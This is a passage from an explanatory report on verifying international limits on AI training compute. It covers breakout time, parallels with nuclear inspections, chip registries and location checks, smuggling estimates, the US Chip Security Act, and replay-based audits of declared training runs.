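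When algorithms improve, both findings can be correct even if the developer has reached the capability the limit was meant to prevent. Suppose the ceiling is 10²⁴ FLOP and physical limits mean a site would need a year to reach it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, then after two years the site could train a model as capable as that year-long run would have produced in about 40 days, without exceeding the ceiling. Fine-tuning and reusing existing models can have the same effect, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025).

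Neither argument easily covers theft, because both concern training. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Chips that can't train the model may still be able to run it, so an inference-only data centre could serve a stolen copy while complying with every limit on its hardware. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* gives rough estimates of how much of the world's model weights a slowdown could protect from covert projects, ranging from 90 per cent if developers published their research to 99.9 per cent under the tightest security. To stop countries from having dangerous models, and not only from training them, a treaty would need rules on securing weights and checks on which models each data centre runs.

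### Breakout time

The site with spotless records is dangerous because its breakout time, the time between deciding to pass the limit and passing it, is only about seven hours. Inspectors with good records could find the breach at the next monthly inspection, but by then the model would exist and the developer could have copied it. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that detection at this stage provides information but no warning.

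To prevent a breach, the verifier and its government must act before the run ends:

time to notice + time to respond < breakout time

With monthly inspections and two weeks to agree on a response, detecting and stopping a violation could take as long as 44 days, about 150 times the seven-hour breakout time at this site. The verifier could instead monitor the site continuously, but detection and response together would still have to take less than seven hours, so someone would need authority to stop the chips without waiting for diplomatic agreement.

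Physical limits can lengthen breakout time, though only while they remain in place. If they slowed training a thousandfold, a forbidden run that would otherwise take seven hours would take about 290 days. But if the operator could restore the original equipment in a week, breakout time would be a week and seven hours. The verifier therefore has to estimate both how much the limits slow training and how long it would take to remove them.

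Passing a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP once would not give a country a decisive advantage, because dozens of existing models already used more than that. A site that could pass it in seven hours would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. A treaty can set its ceiling far below the level that worries governments, so that a developer that crosses it is still far from that level. Better algorithms reduce this margin over time.

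*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a related quantity, the time a country has to respond before a cheating rival overtakes it. In its example, two countries pause AI development when one is six months behind the other, but both keep adding chips, and computing power doubles every six months. If the country that is behind secretly restarts on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it restarts after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. An alarm ten months after the restart would therefore be early enough if the country restarted on the first day, but too late if it restarted a year into the pause.

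These numbers come from an illustrative scenario, and Gan does not present them as forecasts. In the model, being overtaken also counts as a serious loss in itself, although in this scenario the country that was originally ahead still reaches the most advanced AI first if it restarts on schedule. But the basic mechanism requires only that computing power keep growing, which gives negotiators a reason to shorten inspection intervals during a long pause or to limit new chips as well.

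### What nuclear inspectors already do

The International Atomic Energy Agency has long faced versions of these problems. Countries under its safeguards declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check whether the declaration is correct (the material is what and where the country reported) and complete (the country left nothing out). Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared material while Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme in places they did not inspect. The programme's discovery led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access in the countries that accept it. A verifier that checked only declared data centres could likewise miss a prohibited training run elsewhere.

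The agency's mandate also covers timing. Its 1972 model safeguards agreement sets the objective as the "timely detection" of any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. A significant quantity of plutonium is eight kilograms. The agency aims to detect a diversion within one month if the plutonium is already separated, and within three months if it is still in spent fuel, because spent fuel takes longer to turn into a weapon. *Verification for International AI Governance* likewise notes that nuclear breakout time affects how often inspectors need to check.

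The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided both kinds of assurance. Inspectors monitored the declared facilities, while caps on centrifuges and enriched uranium lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb. American officials put that time at two to three months before the deal and about a year under it. The caps gave other governments time to react, so Iran's records did not have to be perfect every day.

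Evidence cannot settle how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, since every visit was also an opportunity to spy. The two sides disagreed about other matters too, and the treaty they signed later that year left underground tests legal.

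Unexplained chip-hours would raise the same problem as unexplained tremors. A verifier might trace 98 per cent of a site's computing and still be unable to rule out a forbidden run in the rest. Opponents of the treaty could then call it unverifiable, and supporters could reply that hiding a run in the remaining 2 per cent would be difficult and risky. Daley expects this kind of dispute and warns that some demands for better evidence will be attempts to kill an agreement.

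The comparison with nuclear inspections fails in several ways. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University, reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. That averages little more than two per facility, which is reasonable when breakout takes months but not when it takes hours. Inspectors may also be able to recover stolen plutonium, whereas a government that surrenders a forbidden model may have kept a copy. Finally, the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall threefold every year, as the compute needed to reach a given AI capability does.

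Inspectors also have to measure different things. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes treaties under which states reported the number, type and location of their weapons, and inspectors checked the reports mostly by simple measurement. Inspectors could count the AI chips in a data centre just as easily, but they could not easily measure the work those chips do. Daley adds that some nuclear agreements relied on both sides accepting that neither could safely attack the other, whereas a country that believed a lead in AI would give it lasting dominance would have much less reason to accept monitoring at all.

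### What each finding asks of the parties

To show that no violation occurred, the prover has to reveal secrets, or at least let equipment that both sides trust examine them. Scher and Thiergart compare the future sensitivity of a government's AI code and weights to that of the locations of its nuclear weapons. Even summary records can reveal a lot. Daley points out that a series of routine reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable a country's computers are, and that the recipient could store the data and analyse it later with better AI.

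Better monitoring can make cooperation harder. A country that fears spying hands over less data, so the other side becomes less certain and asks for more access, which increases the fear. Daley proposes designing the equipment so that the inspected country can check what information left the site, but this is unproven against a hostile state.

Showing that no violation was possible can require much less disclosure. Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors could confirm a limit on communication using network equipment, site visits and security cameras, without reading any code. But such a limit also restricts the operator's legitimate use of its chips. A limit that allows text may be too tight for images and video. It would also prevent large training runs that the treaty permits, unless the operator had separate facilities for them. Scher and Thiergart reserve the most extreme restriction,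 shutting the chips down, for emergencies and transitions because it would also stop valuable services.

Physical limits also blur the line between verification and enforcement. Governments that read a suspicious record still have to decide what to do, but a chip that stops working when its licence expires has already imposed a consequence. Whoever issues the licences could use them to cripple a rival's economy over an unrelated dispute. Baker and colleagues therefore urge caution with verification tools that double as enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

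### Which to prefer, and in what order

The case for relying on records is strongest when governments want AI development to continue under supervision, because developers can keep using their chips for science, commerce and permitted training. Plan A also favours giving developers plenty of computing power, so that they can use safer but less efficient training methods. Records can discourage cheating without catching every violation. With the payoffs that Gan assumes, a 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough. But a country that cheated anyway would have a 68 per cent chance of escaping timely detection, which is poor protection if one forbidden model could cause a catastrophe.

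Physical limits are more attractive to governments that fear the agreement will collapse. Good records of past behaviour do nothing to slow a race once both sides have left the treaty, when they can train on all the chips they installed while it was in force, which the same co-author calls "dry tinder". In the post, a colleague estimates about a 50 per cent chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years, while the co-author puts the risk from a covert project that overtakes the agreement at around 20 per cent. Both figures are personal judgements, but if they are roughly right, a regime designed only to catch secret cheating would neglect the larger danger.

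The post proposes building new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, rather than restricting the number of chips. If the agreement failed, neither country could easily defend its distant chips, but each could destroy its own before the other seized them. This would resemble showing that training above the limit is out of reach, but it would apply only after the agreement collapsed and only if both governments destroyed their chips.

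Clymer argues for starting with physical limits and replacing them later. Measures that governments can install quickly might delay training for a year. Including installation time, engineers would have about two years to develop security features inside the chips, which could be more robust. Plan A, which starts with inference-only data centres, follows a similar order. This order suits current technology because the records needed to show reliably that no violation occurred depend on tools that nobody has yet tested against a determined government.

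The changeover would be risky because breakout time at a site could fall from months to hours as soon as the operator reconnects 100,000 chips for permitted training, and the verifier would be relying on its new records from the first day. Running the record-keeping for some time while the physical limits are still in place would be safer, because a mistake in the records could not yet hide a large training run. Governments could then lift the limits one site at a time, starting with sites small enough that a breach would still take weeks.

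## Finding and counting the chips

Both findings depend on a complete inventory of AI chips. New chips are easier to count because nearly all of them come from a handful of factories, while chips already sold have spread around the world.

### Registering new chips

TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography machines for the most advanced factories. Inspectors could record every chip's serial number as it leaves the production line. Each company that handled the chip would then report receiving it and passing it on, until a data centre reported installing it. This chain of custody lets the verifier check a simple sum:

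chips made = chips at known sites + chips in transit or storage + chips destroyed + chips missing

The registry can show how many chips left the monitored factories and who last reported having them, but not whether those reports are true. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. Even a perfect count at the factory would not have revealed that these buyers were fronts.

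Seven of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* include a registry of chip locations, but only three include inspections of chip factories. The paper gives reasons for optimism about finding and counting chips. Nobody can yet build a secret factory for leading AI chips, and governments could halt production at the few existing factories if tracking failed. However, the paper covers only technical feasibility, not legal and commercial obstacles, which would be large for a measure that stopped TSMC's production.

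### Tracing chips already sold

For existing chips, Scher and colleagues would start with several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors. Inspectors would compare these with the chips they find at each site. A mismatch shows that something is wrong, but not where the missing chips are.

One such mismatch involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites reporting that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, although no court has established this. Conversely, Fortune (2026) relays a report that American officials believe the Chinese developer DeepSeek has a data centre full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia, but are unsure how it got them.

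Public information reveals more about who owns AI chips than about where they are. By the count that *How to Catch a GPU* uses, researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips (78 per cent) to the companies that own them. Using permits, company documents and satellite images, they have located the buildings that house only 15 per cent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used a different method and reached a similar result. Its public data on more than 500 systems cover an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of capacity. Both searches concentrated on large systems, and governments that could demand private sales records should do much better.

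Once a site is in the registry, inspectors don't have to read every serial number. If a share *f* of the registered chips is missing and inspectors look for *n* of them at random, then:

chance of finding at least one gap = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Suppose a company has registered 20,000 chips at a site and 200 are missing. Inspectors who check for 300 of the registered chips, chosen at random, have a 95 per cent chance of finding that at least one is missing. If only 20 are missing, the chance falls to 26 per cent. Twenty H100s would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a loss that small matters only if it recurs at many sites.

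### Searching for undeclared sites

*How to Catch a GPU* treats a data centre with 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 megawatts, as roughly the smallest that satellite images reliably reveal. A data centre that large has cooling equipment unusual for a building of its size, but at about 1,000 chips the equipment looks much like a hospital's or a hotel's. The evidence for this threshold is thin, as the paper acknowledges, because it comes from one study. In that study, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones.

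This blind spot matters more when the limit is lower. Working at 40 per cent of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP but three days to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The 10-megawatt figure also holds only if nobody is trying to hide the site. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that if someone is, inspectors could not rule out a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

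The blind spot also grows as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate that computing per watt improves 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, a given amount of computing would need about a tenth as much power after five years. They therefore recommend tracking chips instead of looking for data centres. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger evidence, including evidence from whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

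Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites, at least to a government searching its own territory. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines sites with 16 H100s, the largest that could go unregistered under the draft by Scher and colleagues. Including cooling, such a site would draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. Very few businesses have such a constant load. Utilities already look for stolen electricity in a similar way. In British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing electricity at thousands of sites, the power company compared readings from its lines with those from customers' meters and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

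Parshall assumes that the readings are trustworthy and leaves out sites that generate their own power. Trusting the readings is reasonable when a government is checking its own companies. Under a treaty, however, a foreign verifier might have to get the readings from the government it suspects.

### How much would remain uncounted

The AI Futures Project's Plan A gives the best-known estimates of how well this could work. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the project expects the United States and China to be able to track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The project reasons that most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and that customer records from Nvidia, TSMC and others would lead to the rest. *Introducing Plan A*, whose author contributed some of the writing to Plan A, gives no range for this figure.

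The AI Futures Project also thinks that unmonitored computing could be as little as 0.1 per cent of the world's total, which is the optimistic end of its 80 per cent confidence interval. In one version of the scenario, a covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s out of 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029, or 0.25 per cent. The AI Futures Project acknowledges substantial uncertainty about these estimates, and members of its team had different intuitions.

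The 98.5 and 0.1 per cent figures are easier to reconcile than they look, because a fixed stock of hidden chips becomes a smaller share of the total as the world builds more monitored ones. If the count missed 1.5 per cent of today's 20.2 million chips, about 300,000 would be hidden. If the world total then grew to 200 million, those hidden chips would make up 0.15 per cent of it.

But the hidden chips would be just as powerful as before. At the speed of H100s, 300,000 of them could still perform 10²⁷ operations in a little over three months. A small share is reassuring if the main worry is that a covert project will overtake everyone else, which the AI Futures Project calculates would take more than a decade. It is much less reassuring if the aim is to keep every model below a fixed limit.

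Estimates of smuggling give some idea of how reliable customer records are. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smugglers have evaded the restrictions. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting its chips. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recounts that on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that smuggling was taking place. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, has mapped smuggling routes through universities and Southeast Asian intermediaries.

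Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first started from court cases and press investigations into chips that had left the legal supply chain, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by how much each sold. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI combined into one estimate. The table also includes estimates by the think tank CNAS (2025) and by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, who built on the CNAS estimate.

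| Estimate | Period | Unit | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | Chips | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | H100-equivalents | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates are not independent, because Epoch AI used part of the CNAS model for its grey-market calculation. The overlap between the ranges is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems. The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling has gone undetected. In its central case, Epoch AI assumes that investigators have detected a quarter of all smuggling, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible.

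Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3 per cent of the world's computing power, twice Plan A's estimate of the share that would escape the count. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because smuggled chips may well be in large data centres that satellites can see, as DeepSeek's reportedly are. Many chips could also go missing without crossing a border illegally.

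Locating 98.5 per cent of the chips would be harder in China alone. The smuggled chips would be about a third of the country's computing power, which implies a total of around two million H100-equivalents. Inspectors could miss no more than about 30,000 of these, so they would have to find almost all of the 660,000 smuggled ones, whose true owners do not appear in Nvidia's customer records. This might be possible with China's full cooperation, but 98.5 per cent looks optimistic if the government wants to keep some chips back.

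### Checking where a chip is

A registry would be more reliable if chips could confirm their own locations. In the leading proposal, a server at a known place sends a random number to the chip. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it, and the server measures how long this took. No signal travels faster than light, so:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

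If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is in roughly the right region, but not its address. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that satellite navigation would be a poor substitute, because its signals do not get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake.

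Researchers and companies have built parts of such a system. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports a demonstration of the timing method on Nvidia H100s. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. It could indicate which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), but Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

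Opinions differ on how much this would achieve. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, and recommends combining it with a central registry. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by a research centre at Georgetown University, also favours the timing method, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. But CSET expects "non-trivial" costs and thinks the method's shortcomings have had too little attention. It thinks the main benefits would be to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive.

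Under a treaty, the method would mainly help keep a registry up to date. It works only on chips that have a protected key and are connected to a network. If a chip stops responding, the verifier must find out whether someone has moved it, switched it off or thrown it away. A chip that responds promptly from the right building could still be used for forbidden work.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring some form of location check on exported chips. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Under the committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad within a year of the law taking effect. The mechanism would show whether anyone had diverted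 the chips.

Instead of a timing check, the department could accept one of several other mechanisms, including periodic inspections. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that "periodic" does not mean random or unannounced, so an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare. The objection is sound because the sampling formula works only if the operator cannot predict what inspectors will check.

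In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

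The act is now part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add it and two other export-control bills, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. One of the other two, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The defence bill's text, published on 8 December, includes all three. As of 9 December, the defence bill still needed to go through the House Rules Committee and final votes in both chambers (Techkoll, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, 2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Congress is on track to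 pass the new controls within days.

If it becomes law, the act could give engineers their first experience of tracking chips on a large scale. But it would not amount to treaty verification, because it covers only exported chips, not those in American data centres, and serves one government's export controls. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that China already opposes the package. A tracking system that began as a tool in a trade dispute may be hard to turn into one that both countries trust.

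### Chinese chips, rented chips and small sites

Tracking at TSMC and Nvidia does not cover the chips China makes for itself. Huawei has its own network of factories and suppliers, which SemiAnalysis describes as vertically integrated. This supply is still fairly small. IFP (2026), an American think tank, estimated in March that a new US rule could allow China to buy up to a million Nvidia H200s, and that these would provide about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture that year. But the inventory would miss a growing number of chips unless inspectors could enter Chinese factories. Plan A assumes they could, with each country auditing the other's production.

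A registry records where a chip is and who owns it, but not who is renting it. A Chinese developer can train a model on chips in Malaysia without owning any of them. Epoch AI's April 2026 smuggling estimate leaves out this kind of access, which was generally legal at the time. The United States has since tightened its rules. From 19 November, exporters need a licence for advanced chips that will go into data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule gives American officials a reason to ask data centres about their customers, but a treaty verifier would need that information for every country with large data centres, including those that had not signed.

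Finally, an inventory of large sites cannot rule out training spread over many small ones. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* concludes that such training could exceed the thresholds in current laws and in the draft by Scher and colleagues. In practice, the largest successful decentralised run has reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. That is well below a limit set near the frontier, but if the frontier is around 10²⁷ FLOP, 0.1 per cent of it is 10²⁴ FLOP, which is the draft's ceiling.

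Inspecting buildings at random could also help, and the same sampling formula applies to them as to chips. Parshall calculates that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, completed within two years, would need about 130 sites with 16 chips each, and that about 235,000 places in the United States could house such a site. Fewer than 3,000 inspections a year would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the sites in those two years. Under less favourable assumptions, it would take about 6,700 a year. The American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

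A smaller run needs fewer sites, so it is harder to find. For 10²⁵ FLOP, the number of inspections rises to between 24,000 and 40,000 a year, even if inspectors never overlook chips at the sites they visit. Parshall does not give an estimate for 10²⁴ FLOP, where random inspections would be even less effective. To enforce a limit that low, a verifier would have to rely mainly on tracking chips before they reach these sites.

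## Checking a declared training run by recomputing parts of it

Once the verifier knows where the chips are, it must check whether the developer has truthfully reported what they were used for. Repeating a declared training run in full would do this, but it would take as much computation as the original. Researchers have therefore developed methods that repeat only a small part of the run, and the developer cannot predict which part.

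Training is suited to being checked in parts because it is a long chain of similar steps. Anyone with the starting state, batch of data and code for a step can recompute it and compare the results.

### From checkpoints to a verdict

The developer first has to keep a record of the run, known as a training transcript. The check then goes as follows:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the starting weights, the code, the data and the order in which the run will use the data. The verifier receives only the hashes.
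2. During training, the developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the run's current state, and sends the verifier a hash of each.
3. When training ends, the developer seals the transcript with a final hash that depends on all the others, so any later change would show.
4. The verifier chooses segments of the run at random.
5. A computer that the verifier trusts loads the checkpoint at the start of each segment and confirms that the checkpoint and data match their hashes. It then recomputes the steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

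The verifier must choose the segments after the developer has sealed the transcript, because a developer who knew the choice in advance could make only those segments accurate. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) proposes choosing them with random numbers from a public beacon, a service that publishes new ones at fixed times, so that neither side can influence the choice. It also explains that a checkpoint must contain more than the weights, because the next step depends on running averages of past gradients, the current step size, the state of the random number generator and the run's position in the data. If any of these is missing, even an honest run may fail to replay.

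The developer can hash its dataset as a Merkle tree, in which each hash covers the hashes below it. It can then disclose one batch and show that it belongs to the committed dataset without revealing the rest. But a checkpoint contains the whole model, so under a treaty the recomputing would have to happen on a trusted cluster.

Hengrui Jia and colleagues published the basic method in 2021 as proof-of-learning. Fang and colleagues (2023) found that early versions of it could be deceived. Shavit's 2023 proposal built replay into a scheme for enforcing rules on large training runs. In the same year, Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud introduced proof-of-training-data. A model briefly predicts examples unusually well after training on them, so a verifier can test whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the batches listed just before it. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*,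 found that such a test does not reliably reveal extra, undeclared data.

### How many checks are enough

The sampling formula for missing chips also applies to false records. If a share *p* of the records in a transcript is false, *k* random checks have a 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ chance of finding at least one. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, the chance of finding at least one with 3,200 checks is 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 96 per cent.

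Those 3,200 checks can be a tiny part of the run if each record is small, such as the work of one layer of the model in one step. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a technical blueprint by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang from June 2026, gives the example of a 100,000-step run on a model with 126 layers. That run would produce 12.6 million records, and 3,200 checks would cover 0.025 per cent of them. The number of checks needed depends on the share of records that are false and hardly at all on the total number of records, so a run ten times as long needs about the same number.

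Random checks are much less likely to catch cheating when only a few records are false. By Xia and colleagues' figures, ten random checks in a 200-step run have a 5 per cent chance of finding a false step if there is only one, a 23 per cent chance of finding at least one if there are five, and a 41 per cent chance if there are ten. Random sampling therefore works best against cheating that has to affect much of the transcript.

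Understating training compute is usually cheating of that kind. If a developer trains on twice as much data as it declared, about half of its steps use batches that do not belong to the committed dataset. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that seven random checks would then have a 99 per cent chance of detecting this. If the developer used only 10 per cent more data, 49 checks would give the same chance.

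For rarer violations, the verifier can concentrate on suspicious steps. Jia and colleagues prioritised the steps with the largest changes in the weights. *ReplayAudit* also looks for sudden changes in the loss, but keeps some checks fully random because the developer supplies these figures and could smooth them. In tests on a model with 7 billion weights, flagging the most unusual steps caught 9 of 15 steps with a wrong step size but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. Compared with purely random checks, flagging cut audit time by 49 and 67 per cent in two settings where it worked, but increased it by 38 per cent when it missed the skipped updates.

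Saving checkpoints also takes a lot of storage. One checkpoint of the 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, so saving one at each of 100,000 steps would need 81 million gigabytes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would keep only the latest 100 checkpoints and occasional earlier ones, from which the rest can be rebuilt. The trusted computer may then have to replay many steps to reach the one being checked.

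### Why an honest run may not replay exactly

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of a sum can affect the answer. If a chip keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

A GPU splits long sums among many small processors and may combine their results in a different order each time. The same chip can therefore produce slightly different weights on a second run, and another type of chip may split the sums differently. These differences can grow because each training step builds on the last. Changing one digit of the weights changes their whole hash, so an honest developer would fail a check that requires the hashes to match.

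One remedy is to use deterministic software, which always adds numbers in the same order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that this slowed the training of a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s by 1.6 per cent when the model read passages of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2 per cent when it read passages of 8,192. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights and matched every bit. Thinking Machines, an AI developer that reportedly uses deterministic software for full-scale training, puts the slowdown at 5 per cent.

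The overhead could be higher for the largest models. Developers often split a single layer among the chips in a server, and when Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues tried deterministic settings for combining the parts, communication speed fell by 64 to 89 per cent. They think custom software could avoid most of this loss. The verifier may also want to replay the run on chips from a supplier it trusts, which requires reproducing how the developer's chips round numbers. Xia and colleagues cite a 2026 system called Hawkeye that exactly reproduces Nvidia's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor.

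Even with deterministic software, chips occasionally miscalculate without warning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect roughly 100 to 1,000 such errors in a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. A verifier who treated every mismatch as a violation would eventually accuse an honest developer.

The other remedy is to accept differences within a small margin, which Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) set by experiment in *OVIG*. They replayed honest training on ten types of GPU, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD, measured how far the gradients differed, and tripled the result to be safe. They then tried several shortcuts that a dishonest contractor might take, such as skipping a tenth of each batch or calculating with less precision. The check caught every shortcut tested, and the average differences ranged from about 700 to 2.4 million times the margin.

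The margin worked less well when the training data changed. A margin that Su and colleagues set on a dataset of mathematics problems rejected 1.1 per cent of honest segments from another dataset. At that rate, 3,200 checks of an honest run would produce about 35 false alarms, and a treaty body would have to investigate each one or recalibrate the margin.

A margin can also leave room for small manipulations. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) found that the rounding errors of a common 16-bit format were too large for a meaningful check of inference. A 32-bit format reduced the errors by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but it is slower. Small manipulations matter more to a customer worried about subtle tampering than to a verifier enforcing a compute ceiling, who is looking for a much larger model or much more data.

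### Which kinds of cheating the 2026 systems address

Four systems published in 2026 combine commitments, random checks and replay. They differ in which parties they guard against and in what the verifier has to trust.

| Work | Tested on | Measured cost | Suspected cheat | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Sharma (Training Witnesses) | Training models with 100 million to 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory, with 1% of updates checked | Malicious developer | Disguised software on the developer's own computers |
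| Su and colleagues (OVIG) | Fine-tuning 24.9 million weights of a 4-billion-weight model | 14.3% more computing, with 5% of segments checked | Contractor that cheats if it pays | An honest majority of auditors |
| Xia and colleagues (ReplayAudit) | Fine-tuning models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights | Audits 67% shorter to 38% longer than with purely random checks | Malicious contractor | An auditor who sees the model and data |
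| Jin and colleagues (AFTUNE) | Fine-tuning language models with 8 and 14 billion weights | 11 to 36% more training time | Hostile cloud provider | A secure enclave in the provider's data centre |

The costs are not directly comparable. OVIG's figure includes the work of five auditors, for example, while AFTUNE's covers only the slowdown in training.

Training Witnesses comes closest to treaty conditions, because it assumes that the developer is malicious and controls the training code, data and memory. At every update, the system multiplies the weights by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hashes the result. This fingerprint is quick to compute, and Liu and Sharma prove that any change to the weights that leaves it intact must alter many of them at once, which makes the change easier to catch in the occasional replays. In the practical version, however, a disguised program on the developer's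 computer produces and signs the record, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot copy, alter or imitate that program. This assumption may be reasonable for their purpose, which was to make machine-learning research more reproducible, but it would be hard to rely on in a treaty, since a government could have a team of specialists spend months attacking the program.

AFTUNE also assumes an opponent who knows the design and controls everything outside the enclave. An enclave is a protected part of a processor that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Enclaves are too small for a large model, so AFTUNE divides the run into blocks of a few layers and a few steps, and the enclave replays one block at a time. For the larger language model, a block took between 30 seconds and two minutes. The client learns the result without seeing the model, which would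 suit a treaty, but Jin and colleagues do not analyze attacks on the enclave itself.

ReplayAudit does not need an enclave, but its auditor sees the checkpoints and the data. A client can demand that access from a contractor, whereas a rival state could not demand it from a developer.

OVIG is the least suitable against a hostile state because it relies on financial penalties. The contractor pays a deposit and loses it if the auditors find a false segment. In Su and colleagues' example, a deposit of $493 is enough to make cheating unprofitable when the auditors check 5 per cent of the segments. No deposit would deter a government that believed a forbidden model would give it a decisive military advantage. OVIG also requires the contractor to show the auditors its evidence, with no protection for private data.

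In all of these systems except Training Witnesses, a client chooses the model, data and settings, and the audit confirms that someone else followed the client's instructions. Under a treaty, the developer would write its own instructions, so the verifier would have to check not only that the developer had followed them but also that they were legal and described the run completely. Baker and colleagues list tests for misleading code and data among the problems researchers must still solve before partial replay is reliable.

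### Proving a computation without showing it

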